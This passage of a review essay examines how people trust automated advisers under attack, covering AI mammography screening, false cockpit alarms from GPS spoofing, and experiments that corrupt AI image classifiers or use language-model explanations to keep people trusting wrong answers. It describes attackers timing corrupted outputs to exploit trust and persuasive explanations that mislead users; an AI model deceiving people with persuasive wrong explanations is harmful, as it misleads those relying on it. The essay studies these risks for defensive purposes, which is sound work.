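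The researchers tested a single AI model, which they had built themselves, on reduced-resolution images. Commercial systems may be harder to fool, but Zhou and colleagues thought that better image generators might make alterations harder to spot.

Later work gives some reason to be less confident in the human check. Zhou and colleagues expected radiologists to catch simpler attacks, which change the AI's answer without visibly changing the image, because the answer would not match what the radiologists saw. But in the experiments by Dratsch and the eye-tracking team, radiologists often went along with AI output that did not match the image. Those experiments did not use altered images, so they do not change the 2021 percentages. Sánchez's review also does not include tampering among the four risks of relying on AI that it covers.

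### Removing the last reader

No mammography trial has reached full automation, in which the AI alone would clear or recall every woman. The closest is a Spanish trial, led by Esperanza Elías-Cabot, of 31,301 women. As Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* (2026), the trial's AI strategy treated low-risk examinations as normal with no human reading, which left radiologists about a third of the total. The detection rate rose by 15%, and the recall rate by almost as much. But according to *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms*, a page by ScreenPoint Medical, which makes Transpara, every examination also went through standard double reading by two radiologists, including those the AI cleared.

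An earlier Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, found in 2023 that AI alone performed about as well as two radiologists. Here too, "alone" needs qualifying, because two radiologists still discussed any examination the AI flagged before anyone recalled the woman.

False alarms are one obstacle to automating further. MASAI's AI gave its top score to 3,800 women, while the radiologists recalled 1,110 from the whole AI group. Recalling everyone with the top score would have more than tripled the number of recalls. Another obstacle is that about 15% of the recalls were due to symptoms the women reported, and an AI that only reads images would not have that information. Sánchez describes a fully automated system in eye screening, which detects diabetic eye disease without a specialist checking its results. It correctly clears 90.7% of healthy people. At that rate, MASAI's AI group would have had about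 4,900 false positives instead of 772.

Another obstacle is the size of the trial. MASAI needed 100,000 women to test for a 20% increase in interval cancers. A health service that wanted to rule out a 10% increase would need nearly four times as many, because the required number is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the increase being ruled out. The women would also have to accept that their images might not be seen by a person, and any harm might not show for two years.

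A convincing trial would randomly assign women to screening with no human reader and would have to show several things:

- Interval cancers do not become more common, particularly among women whose images nobody read.
- Recalls stay at a level the clinics can handle.
- The extra cancers found are worth treating, which would show up as fewer advanced cancers in later rounds and eventually fewer deaths.
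- The result holds for new software versions, other mammography machines and other populations.
- Someone notices if the AI starts to fail.

Sánchez describes a program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hundreds of American hospitals used before anyone evaluated it independently. The program missed two-thirds of cases, and doctors had not noticed because each saw only one alert at a time. If AI cleared mammograms without a human reader, a screening programme could learn of a similar failure only from interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, unless it kept sending a random sample of cleared images to radiologists.

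### The dispute over replacing readers

Those who favour using fewer readers point to the shortage of radiologists. In the news release on MASAI's final results, quoted by the medical publisher AJMC, Jessie Gommers said that the findings could justify using AI to ease radiologists' workload, which would give them time for other work and might shorten waiting times. Fredrik Strand, the senior author of ScreenTrustCAD, went further, telling the radiology news site AuntMinnie that AI can now "assist and replace radiologist reads". The best argument for leaving some images unread comes from PRAIM, for which Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if no radiologist had read the examinations tagged as normal. The detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, the recall rate 15% lower, and radiologists would have had 56.7% fewer examinations to read. In the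 AI group, reading the examinations tagged as normal had led to 1,905 recalls and only 20 cancers, about 95 recalls for each cancer.

That calculation leaves out the cancers nobody found. If the tag made radiologists careless, the 20 cancers understate the benefit of reading those images properly. Data on interval cancers would help show whether this happened, but the study did not yet have them.

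Critics want AI to remain an aid. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain in *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves breast cancer screening* praised MASAI for using AI as decision support and "not as a substitute for the radiologist". In *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (2024), five radiology societies question the common assumption that a radiologist and an AI will catch each other's mistakes, citing the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. If a radiologist who has seen the AI's answer adds little, keeping that radiologist is less of a safeguard than it appears, and removing the second, independent reader is also riskier.

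The case for keeping a human reader is strongest where the AI flags an image as suspicious, since radiologists prevented thousands of unnecessary recalls in MASAI. It is weaker where the AI flags nothing, because a reader finds few cancers in those images and may be inclined to agree with the AI anyway. A programme could keep some independent checking of those images at low cost by hiding the AI's score from a random share of readers.

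The possible loss of skill is a further reason for caution. Sánchez cites a Polish study of 19 experienced doctors who look for growths in the bowel. Before their clinics introduced AI, they found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI. The study was not randomised, and other changes could explain the drop. But if radiologists lose skill in the same way, a programme might be unable to return to double reading when the AI fails.

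Health services are adopting AI-supported screening before these questions are settled. Kristina Lång, who led MASAI, says that many Swedish regions have started to use it, and calls it "a rather low bar to get started". ScienceBlog reports that further randomised trials are under way in Norway, Australia and the UK. A region that adopts MASAI's method could restore the second reader within weeks because it still employs radiologists who read mammograms every day, whereas a region that stopped human reading altogether would have to train new readers first.

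## Airline cockpits: false warnings and pilots' trust

The two cockpit warning systems in this case use rules rather than AI. They sound an alarm when a measurement crosses a fixed limit. The altered mammograms existed only in an experiment, but false signals have affected tens of thousands of real flights. Pilots also have only seconds to respond, while a radiologist can look at an image again.

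The Ground Proximity Warning System warns pilots that their aircraft is about to hit the ground. The basic version uses a downward-pointing radar to measure the aircraft's height and how fast the ground is getting closer. An enhanced version also compares the aircraft's position with a stored map of terrain, runways and obstacles, so it can warn of a mountain ahead. If the danger is close, a recorded voice calls "Pull up" and the crew climb steeply to a safe altitude.

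The Traffic Collision Avoidance System exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft. It first announces that another aircraft is near. If that aircraft keeps coming, the system commands the pilot to climb, descend or hold the current vertical speed. The systems on the two aircraft automatically coordinate these commands so that the aircraft move apart. Pilots must obey within seconds. They can also switch the system to a lower mode that announces traffic without giving commands, or put it on standby, which turns it off.

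The machine gathers and analyses the information and chooses the action, and the pilot carries it out. The pilot is formally in the loop, but airlines deliberately train pilots to respond by reflex, without the kind of review that the National Research Council's panel hoped to prompt by having air traffic controllers speak their instructions.

One reason is that crews may have little time to check an alarm. An aircraft descending at 3,000 feet a minute from a height of 500 feet hits the ground in ten seconds. The other is that obeying a false alarm usually costs little. Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues estimated in *A View from the Cockpit* (2020) that breaking off a landing costs a Boeing 737 about $77 in extra fuel and a second approach about $139. If a crash cost $500 million (an invented figure) and obeying cost only the fuel, crews should obey when more than one alarm in about 2.3 million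 is genuine. If delay and the risks of a sudden climb raised the cost of obeying to $10,000, the threshold would still be one in 50,000.

This holds for a single alarm. If the same false alarm returns on every approach, a crew who always obey it will never land.

### Thirty pilots and three kinds of false signal

Smith and colleagues, from the University of Oxford and the Swiss defence procurement agency armasuisse, tested how 30 pilots respond to repeated false signals. All the pilots were qualified on the Airbus A320 or had been until recently. The captains had flown commercially for a median of 19 years.

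Each pilot flew four trips of about half an hour in a simulator built from two gaming computers. The first was for practice. On each of the other three, the researchers simulated an attack that produced false collision-avoidance commands, a false terrain alarm, or false guidance from the instrument landing system, a radio aid that leads aircraft down to the runway. Every pilot faced the attacks in the same order. The pilots flew alone, in good weather. The experimenter pressed buttons for them on request and played the air traffic controller, but gave no advice.

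| | Collision commands | Terrain alarm | Landing guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was false | Repeated commands to avoid aircraft that did not exist | "Pull up" shortly before landing, again on each new approach | A descent path leading too far along the runway, with no alarm |
| First response | 29 obeyed the commands while the system was in full mode | 20 broke off the approach, 10 landed | 26 broke off the approach, 4 landed |
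| What followed | 26 lowered the mode, and 11 of them ended with it off | 12 switched the system off, 8 more landed with it on | Those who had broken off mostly used another way to land |
| Pilots who thought the aircraft was less safe | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Most pilots worked out that the collision commands were false because the intruding aircraft behaved oddly, the controller could not see them, and the commands came far too often. Some pilots said they normally get one a year at most. Yet the pilots who switched the collision-avoidance system to a lower mode first obeyed about 4.5 commands on average, each requiring a steep climb or descent. They had no checklist for false commands, so they had to weigh the distraction against the loss of protection themselves.

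Their solutions varied. Two pilots returned to the departure airport. Six took avoiding action of their own, such as climbing above the planned altitude, which could have brought them closer to real traffic just as they were reducing their protection from it. Three kept the system in full mode because they thought that lowering it was too risky. (A fourth did not know that the simulator allowed it.)

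Pilots dealt with the terrain alarm faster. The alarm sounded at about 500 feet, and those who broke off the first approach were climbing again from an average of about 400 feet. Of the ten who landed instead, seven had recognised the alarm as false, and five of those said that the good weather let them disregard it. They were not necessarily breaking any rule, because a crew close to the airport and completely certain of their position may usually continue. On the second approach, eleven of the remaining 20 switched the system off, eight landed with it on, and one broke off again before switching it off on the third. That makes 12 who switched it off. (One passage in the paper implies 18, but that is the number who landed with it on.)

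The false landing guidance, by contrast, produced no alarm, and everything looked normal at first. Most pilots noticed the error only when they saw that the lights beside the runway disagreed with their instruments. Those who broke off the landing did so at an average height of 930 feet, a little over a minute from touchdown. In fog, pilots might have noticed the error later or not at all.

The landing guidance shows how an adversary can get an operator to accept a false output. The pilots also obeyed the two alarms' false warnings at first, but then they began to ignore the system.

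Every collision command in the scenario was false, so a pilot who stopped trusting the system and switched it off had judged its reliability at that moment correctly. Switching it off would be under-reliance only if a real aircraft approached. Smith and colleagues never simulated a real threat after the false ones, so their experiment shows how readily pilots give up the protection but not how often they would then need it.

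Several features of the setup could have changed the numbers, not all in the same direction. A pilot flying alone has more to do, which makes a distracting alarm harder to tolerate. The participants knew the study was about cyber attacks, so they probably suspected a false alarm sooner than an ordinary crew would. A terrain alarm is easier to dismiss in good weather. Suspicion from one flight may have carried over to the next, and because the order was fixed, the researchers could not separate this from the effect of the attack itself. There was also no comparison flight with an ordinary technical fault, so the results don't show whether pilots treat an attacked system differently from a broken one.

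After each of the two alarm scenarios, 29 of the 30 pilots reported at least some distrust of the system. One compared the collision commands to "crying wolf". But Smith and colleagues measured only temporary trust during the scenario, so their results don't show whether a pilot who switched off the terrain warning on one flight would distrust it on a flight the next day.

### False satellite signals on real flights

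Nine of the pilots who received the false landing guidance avoided it by using satellite navigation for their approach instead. In some parts of the world, satellite navigation is now the less reliable of the two.

OPSGROUP, a network of people who work in international flight operations, published the *Report of the 2024 GPS Spoofing Workgroup* (2024), which is the work of 950 pilots, controllers, engineers and others. The report traces the current wave of spoofing to September 2023, when about 20 aircraft reported similar failures around Baghdad. False satellite signals were affecting about 300 flights a day by January 2024 and about 1,500 a day by August. They affected 41,000 flights between mid-July and mid-August 2024. The Zurich University of Applied Sciences and the company SkAI Data Services estimated these flight counts from the positions that aircraft broadcast. The true number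 could be much higher, because this method does not detect every case.

A spoofed aircraft may calculate the wrong position, altitude and time. Satellite data feeds at least 16 important systems on a modern airliner, so the effects spread. Some aircraft have turned off course without their crews knowing.

The enhanced terrain warning relies on satellite altitude. If spoofing makes that altitude low enough, the system calculates that the aircraft is about to hit the ground. The warning computer can also keep false data after the satellite receiver has recovered, so a crew may get a false alarm at their destination, long after leaving the affected area. The basic part of the system uses radar and is immune to satellite spoofing. Smith and colleagues simulated a false alarm from that basic part, so their results help show how pilots treat a false "Pull up", but they did not simulate a false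 alarm caused by spoofing.

Many crews now hear the false "Pull up" warning at cruising altitude, far above any terrain. The trained response, a steep climb, is dangerous there because an aircraft at cruise has little speed to spare, and the climb can slow it until the wings stop producing enough lift. OPSGROUP received reports of speed falling rapidly into the red band on the display. The climb can also injure passengers and cabin crew who aren't wearing seat belts.

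The climb also surprises the air traffic controller. While a crew respond to a terrain warning, the collision system issues no commands, so a false terrain alarm can send an aircraft through other traffic with less protection against a collision.

OPSGROUP found no case of anyone deliberately targeting a civilian aircraft. Almost all the spoofing signals come from military units trying to divert drones, missiles or ships, and airliners receive them too. In August 2024 Ukraine destroyed a disused oil rig in the Black Sea that Russian forces had used to spoof ships, and the number of spoofed flights in the area fell considerably.

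Pilots' loss of trust is therefore mostly a side effect, which makes it harder to prevent. The units that send the signals gain nothing from pilots' distrust, but it also gives them little reason to stop. In its *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026), the International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, names the military as the main source of deliberate interference with satellite navigation systems (GNSS) such as GPS. It reports that some states have continued despite requests to stop from the United Nations' aviation agency.

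### What has been counted and what pilots fear

The apparent frequency of false terrain alarms depends on who keeps the records. OPSGROUP reports that one air traffic control centre, which it does not name, logged 595 cases of spoofing in the first seven months of 2024. The centre also attributed 36 terrain alarms and eight climbs without clearance to spoofing. If all 36 alarms were among the 595 cases, about 6% of the cases involved one.

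The figure from an airline is much higher. *Operational Challenges and Best Practices in Managing GNSS RFI*, a set of slides by Treeriya, a captain at Thai Airways, lists 795 recorded effects of lost or false satellite signals in 2024 and 2025. About a third of them (255) were "terrain pull up" alarms. Controllers learn of an alarm only if the crew mention it or start to climb, which probably explains much of the gap. The two records also count different things, so neither gives a general rate.

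Treeriya reports that spoofing affected 499 of 2,793 flights, or 18%. The slides do not explain which flights were counted in the 2,793. They may be flights on affected routes or flights with some reported interference, so 18% is not necessarily the share of all the airline's flights that spoofing affected. About 82% of all the events happened during cruise, but Treeriya does not break this down by type of alarm.

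IATA has the largest set of data, which comes from aircraft instead of voluntary reports. The rate at which aircraft lost the satellite signal roughly doubled from 28.1 times per 1,000 flights in 2021 to 56.1 in 2024, then rose slightly to a provisional 57.1 in 2025. Signal loss can have several causes, and the rate does not measure spoofing, in which a receiver accepts a false signal. An aircraft that accepts a false signal may not register a loss. IATA is developing a separate measure for spoofing.

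In the most recent guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), a July 2026 web post titled *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing*, Franklin (2026) writes that interference is becoming part of normal operations for many crews. Franklin stresses that the aircraft remains fully controllable and that the main difficulty is often uncertainty, because a crew may not know at first whether they have a technical fault, a problem limited to their own aircraft, or interference across the whole area. The post gives no new counts.

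In OPSGROUP's survey of almost 2,000 people, nearly all of them pilots, about 70% rated their concern about spoofing's effect on flight safety as very high or extreme. However, 74% of respondents had experienced spoofing themselves, a figure OPSGROUP warns against applying to all crews. People who have experienced spoofing are more likely to answer a survey about it, and probably more likely to be worried.

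OPSGROUP also believes that crews have already lost trust in terrain warnings and now react to them late. This is plausible and fits what happened in the simulator, but it is the group's judgment, drawn from crew reports and discussion, and the group publishes no measured reaction times. Researchers recorded what pilots did in the simulator, but only in response to false alarms, and airlines have counted the alarms on real flights without recording how crews responded. None of these sources shows how often crews ignore a genuine warning after a series of false ones, which would be the most important figure. IATA mentions a proposal to analyse terrain alarms linked to interference during arrivals and departures, which could be a start.

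### When to switch off the terrain warning

Crews can stop the false alarms by inhibiting the look-ahead part of the system. This is less drastic than the choice the pilots faced in the simulator, because the basic radar warning still works. But the basic warning gives crews less notice, and the look-ahead part exists to warn them about a mountain before the ground beneath them starts to rise.

Crews who leave the warning on face false alarms and unnecessary climbs, and they get increasingly used to ignoring it. Switching it off leaves them with less protection against flying an airworthy aircraft into the ground, one of the worst kinds of accident. OPSGROUP considers the large number of flights operating without the enhanced warning one of the greatest safety concerns. On some of those flights, spoofing disabled the warning without the crew choosing to switch it off.

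The dilemma is easier to handle if the answer depends on the phase of flight. The table gives OPSGROUP's advice and the reasons for it.

| Phase | Benefit of the look-ahead warning | Harm from a false one | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise in an affected area | Almost none, since the ground is far below | Stall, injuries, an unexpected climb into traffic | Inhibit it if the airline's procedures allow |
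| After leaving the area | Small until the descent | The same, because false data may remain | Wait for about ten minutes of normal satellite readings, then restore the settings |
| Approach to landing | Large, especially in cloud or near mountains | A needless climb, and distraction close to the ground | Agree in advance how to treat each type of warning, and always obey the basic one |

The first row is easy to defend, provided that crews restore the warning before they descend. Safety then depends on someone remembering which mode the system is in, as with the Patriot batteries on standby. OPSGROUP suggests that crews tie the reminder to a place on the route rather than a time, which is sensible when the aircraft's clock may be wrong.

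Restoring the settings does not always restore the protection, though. A satellite receiver may seem to have recovered from spoofing and then fail hours later, because it has kept false data about satellites that were below the horizon during the spoofing. OPSGROUP thinks this may have happened on a United Airlines flight from Delhi to Newark in August 2024. The aircraft was spoofed near the start of the flight, and its position data stayed erratic for the rest of the journey.

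Briefly cutting power to the warning computer may clear its false data. Operators that do this told OPSGROUP they had no more false alarms later in the flight, but the evidence is anecdotal. Manufacturers and regulators have traditionally opposed such resets because a pilot might leave their seat or pull the wrong circuit breaker, and on some aircraft the breakers are outside the cockpit. Some crews do it anyway without approval. An approved procedure would probably be safer than leaving each crew to improvise.

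The last row of the table is the hardest to follow, because a crew close to the ground would have to tell a basic warning from a look-ahead one while a voice is calling "Pull up". OPSGROUP recommends replacing the immediate reflex with a short evaluation of perhaps five seconds. At cruise this pause does almost no harm and could prevent a stall, but near the ground it could be fatal. An aircraft closing on the ground at 3,000 feet a minute loses 250 feet in five seconds, half the height at which the simulator alarm sounded. The pause therefore makes sense as a rule for cruising altitude, or for crews who can plainly see where they are, but not as a general replacement for the reflex.

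### Checks, training and better receivers

To recognise a false signal, crews need a source of information that the signal does not reach. OPSGROUP, IATA and Thai Airways all advise them to compare the satellite position with ground-based radio beacons. Crews can also compare the aircraft's clock with a wristwatch, or ask the controller where radar shows them. These checks are simple, but each has a limit:

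- Authorities have been removing radio beacons to save money, on the assumption that satellites would replace them. OPSGROUP wants them to reconsider, and IATA wants them to keep a minimum network.
- Many newer aircraft have an inertial system, which works out position from the aircraft's own movements, but correct it with satellite data. The corrected position can then be false in the same way as the one it is supposed to check.
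- Controllers who guide lost aircraft have less attention for everyone else. At the centre in OPSGROUP's report, 382 aircraft needed such guidance in seven months.

Thai Airways also tells its crews to switch off the satellite input to the navigation computer in affected areas. This protects the aircraft's route but not its terrain warning, which receives satellite data separately. OPSGROUP found that crews commonly believed it protected both.

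IATA also recommends a check on the ground. Software at the control centre compares each aircraft's reported altitude with the minimum safe altitude for the area, and alerts the controller if the aircraft is too low or soon will be. The reported altitude is based on air pressure, so it does not depend on satellites. The check restores some protection for crews who have inhibited their own warning. However, it is slower than a cockpit alarm because the controller must notice the alert and then radio the crew, and it works only where the control centre has the equipment and keeps its settings up to date.

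Training could help crews recognise spoofing sooner. In the simulator study, 28 of the 30 pilots thought simulator training for such attacks would be valuable, though they were answering the person who had just run the experiment. Smith and colleagues did not test whether training improved pilots' responses. Some participants warned that such training can teach pilots to ignore or distrust their instruments. A course consisting only of false alarms would have that effect, so it would be better to mix false warnings with genuine ones, so that pilots practise obeying warnings as well as telling the two kinds apart.

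According to OPSGROUP, few operators offered adequate simulator training in 2024, partly because the effects are hard to reproduce. The group wanted crews to practise breaking off an approach at 4,000 feet, for example, because they usually train for this much closer to the ground.

The remaining option is to block the false signal, or at least detect it. When OPSGROUP reported, airliners had no dedicated cockpit warning for spoofing. Some airlines detected spoofing from the ground when an aircraft transmitted the wrong time, and then messaged the crew. A receiver could also reject a position that suddenly jumps by 60 nautical miles or more, but only if it still has a recent true position for comparison.

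Using more satellite systems and frequencies gives only temporary protection, because spoofers can imitate any signal that is public and unauthenticated. OPSGROUP prefers an antenna that can filter out signals from suspicious directions, like those on some military aircraft. OPSGROUP put the price at $10,000 to $100,000, and airlines would also have to deal with American export controls and safety certification.

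OPSGROUP also wants future aircraft to let crews disconnect a contaminated receiver from every other system. This would stop the false terrain alarms without anyone switching the warning off. But the look-ahead function needs a satellite altitude, so with the receiver disconnected the crew would have only the basic warning. To keep the full warning during spoofing, the aircraft needs either a receiver that can still find the true signal or another reliable source of altitude.

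## Experiments in which an adversary corrupts an AI adviser

The simulator experiment with airline pilots ended when the false signals did, so it could not show whether the pilots would have kept distrusting the system once it worked again. Laboratory researchers can test this directly by corrupting some of an AI system's answers, stopping, and then counting how often people follow the correct answers that come next.

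Few experiments have had an adversary corrupt an AI adviser. In computer science, an adversarial attack usually means a small change to an input, such as faint noise in a photograph, that makes an AI model give a wrong answer. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position*, screened 9,275 papers on such attacks from 2021 onwards and found nine that dealt seriously with the people who use the model. They filtered the list with keywords and automatic text matching before checking by hand, so they probably missed some. But even for the subject to make up 5% of the list, they would have to have missed about fifty papers for each one they found.

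### Wrong answers about birds

In *Strategic Adversarial Attacks in AI-assisted Decision Making* (2023), Lu, Li and colleagues paid 225 people on an online job marketplace to sort bird photographs into nine kinds, such as sparrows and gulls. For each photograph, participants gave their own answer, saw the AI's answer, and then gave a final one. The AI was an image classifier that had scored 96% in tests.

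Each participant saw 26 photographs. The researchers added noise to five of the first 16, which corrupted the AI's answers. The AI identified the last ten, which were unaltered, correctly, so any participant whose final answer differed from the AI's on those was wrong. Participants also needed the help, because in a pilot study without AI, no more than two-thirds of people agreed on what any of these ten birds was, so at most two-thirds can have been right.

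The researchers varied which of the AI's answers they corrupted and how wrong those answers were. For some participants they corrupted the answers for five photographs picked at random, and for others the answers for five photographs on which people tend to feel sure. They treated agreement in the pilot study as a sign that people felt sure. The corrupted answer was either any wrong kind of bird or the kind that the classifier rated as least like the one in the photograph.

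| What the researchers measured | Corrupting "sure" photographs, compared with random ones | p-value | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance: share of the last ten final answers that matched the AI's | Lower | 0.031 | 2.1% |
| Trust: questionnaire rating at the end | Lower | 0.07 | 1.5% |
| Switching: how often participants who first disagreed with the AI changed to its answer | No clear difference | Not significant | Not given |

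A p-value of 0.031 means that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 3% of the time. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if that figure is below 5%, so the result for reliance is significant and the one for trust narrowly misses the threshold. Both effects are small. Trust and reliance did not clearly depend on how wrong the AI's answer was.

The likely explanation is that people can lose trust only over errors they notice. The participants did not learn the right answer after each photograph, so they could judge the AI only by what they already knew. Someone who knows gulls will notice when the AI labels one a sparrow, but may accept a wrong label on an unfamiliar bird. Two of the researchers had found earlier that people judge an AI by how often it agrees with them on questions they feel sure about. Even in the groups with random errors,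 people felt sure about roughly half of the first 16 photographs, so on average two or three of the five errors would have been easy to spot. The experiment therefore compared groups that saw more and fewer noticeable errors, which may partly explain why the difference was small.

A bigger limitation is that every participant saw five corrupted answers. Lu and colleagues write about how far trust and reliance decreased, but they had no unattacked group for comparison. Their experiment compares two ways of choosing which answers to corrupt (which they call the "timing" of the attack), so the attack as a whole may have lowered reliance a great deal in every group, or hardly at all.

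The finding also depends on the measure. The researchers' measure of reliance includes every participant who had already picked the right bird before seeing the AI's answer. Switching is closer to what most people mean by relying on advice, and it showed no clear difference. The switching measure uses fewer photographs per person, so it is noisier and could have missed a real effect, but one significant result out of three is still modest evidence.

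### Trust as a hidden state

Lu and colleagues also built a mathematical model of how a person's trust changes from one AI answer to the next. Researchers can't observe trust directly while a person works, only whether the person accepts or rejects each answer. They therefore used a hidden Markov model, in which the person is always in one of a few unobserved trust states. The person may move to another state when an answer appears, with a probability that depends on the current state, whether the person feels sure about the task, and whether someone has corrupted the answer. Each state also has its own probability that the person will accept the answer. The researchers estimate both sets of probabilities from records of what people accepted and rejected.

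In a small invented example, a person is either trusting or wary. A trusting person accepts 90% of correct answers on moderately hard tasks, and a wary person accepts 40%. After a correct answer, a trusting person stays trusting 98% of the time, and a wary person becomes trusting 18% of the time. After an obvious error, half of all trusting people become wary, and all wary people stay wary.

If *p* is the chance that the person is trusting, each correct answer changes it to 0.98*p* + 0.18(1 − *p*). A person who sees only correct answers settles at 90%. One obvious error halves that to 45%, and then it slowly recovers:

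| Point in the sequence | Chance the person is trusting | Chance they accept a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before the error | 90% | 85% |
| First correct answer afterwards | 54% | 67% |
| Fifth | 75% | 78% |
| Tenth | 85% | 83% |

Over those ten answers, the person rejects about 0.8 more correct answers on average than they would have without the error.

The example also shows how the model estimates trust from behaviour. If the person rejects the first correct answer after the error, the estimated probability that they are trusting falls from 54% to 16%. If they accept it, the probability rises only to 73%, because wary people also accept advice when they have no better idea. One accepted answer is therefore weak evidence that an operator's trust has recovered.

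A hospital or an air force could use such a model to notice that its staff have stopped trusting a system that works. The researchers instead used it to test whether an attacker who tracked trust could do more damage with each attack. The attacker did, but the people in the test were simulated. The main version of the model also assumes that everyone's trust follows the same probabilities, which is unlikely to be true of real staff.

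Based on their results, Lu and colleagues suggest protecting the tasks on which people feel most sure. Developers could work harder to make the AI robust on those tasks, or use them as honeypots, decoys that reveal an attacker who targets them. A screening programme, for example, could mix in images whose correct reading every radiologist knows and raise an alarm if the AI misreads one.

This is a good way to protect trust, but it concentrates effort on easy tasks, where people need the AI least. An error on a hard task causes less distrust because the person doesn't catch it, so the wrong answer is more likely to become the final decision. Developers with a limited budget would have to divide it between preventing distrust and preventing mistakes that nobody notices. The honeypots are cheaper than general robustness and could serve both purposes if an attacker who corrupts hard tasks also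 corrupts some easy ones.

### Which errors damage trust most

An experiment with an error-free comparison group gives a better idea of how much a single error can reduce trust. *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025) reports one in which 364 online participants played either military operators looking for security risks or moderators protecting children from harmful images. Each participant saw 14 images with an AI's verdict on each. In most groups, exactly one verdict was a false alarm, flagging something harmless as dangerous. The false alarm came first, last or at a random point, and other people had rated it beforehand as severe or not severe.

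On a scale from 1 to 5, trust averaged 3.03 in the severe conditions and 3.27 in the mild ones. It was lowest when a severe error came last, at 2.72, compared with 3.35 when a mild error came last. A severe final error therefore lowered trust considerably, even though the system was right 13 times out of 14. One participant wrote that it "'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one."

The two experiments defined the size of an error differently, which may explain why severity mattered in Freel and colleagues' experiment but size made no clear difference in the bird experiment. Lu and colleagues used the classifier's measure of similarity to choose the most wrong bird, and they suspect that people see those similarities differently. Freel and colleagues used people's judgments and chose errors that would have had serious consequences, whereas even a large error about a bird, such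 as calling a gull a sparrow, harms nobody.

The timing result has two possible explanations. People may give more weight to recent events, as Freel and colleagues think. Or trust may fall by the same amount after any error and then recover, in which case participants who saw the error last answered the questionnaire before their trust had recovered. The invented example above would produce the same pattern without giving recent events extra weight. Asking for a rating after every image would help distinguish the two explanations.

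Freel and colleagues also conclude that people are more forgiving when less is at stake, on the grounds that the severe final error significantly lowered trust only in the military role. Compared with no error, it lowered trust by 0.85 points in the military role and by a non-significant 0.55 points in the moderator role. This is weak evidence that the roles differ. With about 23 people in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a real drop of half a point, and the role itself had no significant effect in the overall test.

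Distrust of one drone can also lower a pilot's trust in the whole system. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* describes research on this "pull-down effect" by the US Air Force and two contractors. Experienced pilots could tell the reliable drones from the unreliable ones, so the effect may be avoidable. If less experienced operators can't, an adversary who corrupts one drone could make them stop relying on several that work.

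### Suspicion and warnings

In *Operator Suspicion and Human-Machine Team Performance under Mission Scenarios*, Gay, Horowitz and colleagues (2019) ran eight mission scenarios with 32 air-force officers, who supervised an uncrewed ground vehicle that might come under cyber attack. Unlike the participants who sorted birds, the officers had an alarm, a program called a sentinel that was supposed to alert them to attacks. In some scenarios it missed an attack, and in others it raised a false alarm.

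More suspicion went with worse performance, both in the quality of the officers' decisions and in the time they took. The clearest difficulties came when an attack happened and the sentinel gave no alert. The officers became more suspicious, looked for more information and took longer. They also disagreed widely about what to do. The researchers rated 17.2% of these responses as less desirable and counted 21.9% as over-reliance. When the sentinel raised a false alarm, by contrast, 95.3% of responses were highly desirable. (These percentages match 11, 14 and 61 out of 64 responses, which would mean that each officer faced two scenarios of each kind.)

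An attack without an alert is a harder problem than a false alarm, and it also gives an officer more reason for suspicion. The situation could therefore explain both the suspicion and the poor decisions, so these results don't show that less suspicious officers would have done better. To test whether suspicion itself affects decisions, researchers would have to make some officers more suspicious than others before putting them all through the same attack.

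The more useful finding is that suspicion rose when an alert came with a real attack, but not when an alert came alone. Gay's dissertation in the same line of research, *Operator Suspicion and Detection/Response to Cyber-Attacks on Unmanned Systems*, explains that an alert can prompt an operator to search more widely, and that what the search turns up may then raise suspicion. Treating an alert as a reason to look probably helped the officers deal with false alarms better than the airline pilots did, since pilots train to obey a "Pull up" warning before checking it.

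The officers also faced only a few false alarms, so the good result may not hold against an adversary who keeps setting them off.

### Explanations that keep trust in wrong answers

In all of these experiments, distrust was at least part of the problem. An attacker may instead want people to keep trusting wrong answers, and could use an AI system's explanations to achieve this. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) showed 205 people 40 exam questions each, with an AI's answer and a short explanation written by a language model. Ten of the answers were right and 30 were wrong. The participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and gave the main reason for their rating.

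They most often gave the explanation as the reason, in about 65% of cases whether the answer was right or wrong. In those cases they trusted wrong answers almost as much as right ones:

| Ratings included | Average trust in wrong answers | Average trust in right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Participant cited the explanation | 4.53 | 4.59 |
| Participant cited their own knowledge | 4.47 | 5.76 |
| Easy questions | 3.69 | 4.98 |
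| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 |
| Politics and history | 3.71 | 5.00 |
| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 |

The first row is the paper's main result, but it exaggerates the danger because participants who recognised a wrong answer would often have cited their own knowledge, and so would not appear in that row. Across all ratings, participants trusted right answers about 0.37 points more than wrong ones on a seven-point scale. The difference is statistically clear but small, given that three-quarters of the answers were wrong.

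The other rows are more worrying because they show where people could not tell wrong answers from right ones. On hard questions, participants trusted wrong answers slightly more than right ones, by about 0.2 points, and they did the same in medicine and business. This fits the bird experiment. People rated the AI lower for errors on subjects they knew something about, but hardly did so on other subjects.

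The experiment does not show how much the explanations themselves contributed, because every answer came with one. People who know no medicine might have trusted wrong answers just as much without explanations. There is some evidence that wording matters, since explanations with citations or statistics in a neutral tone earned more trust than flattering or emotional ones. Before the experiment, Fan and colleagues removed the least convincing explanations, as an attacker might.

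Participants never had to act on an answer either, so the results are about trust, not reliance. They were also students and online workers, not professionals judging questions in their own field. Fan and colleagues acknowledge this, and their results suggest that it matters, because participants who drew on their own knowledge were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But the researchers used Llama 3.3, a model from 2024, and newer models may write more convincing explanations.

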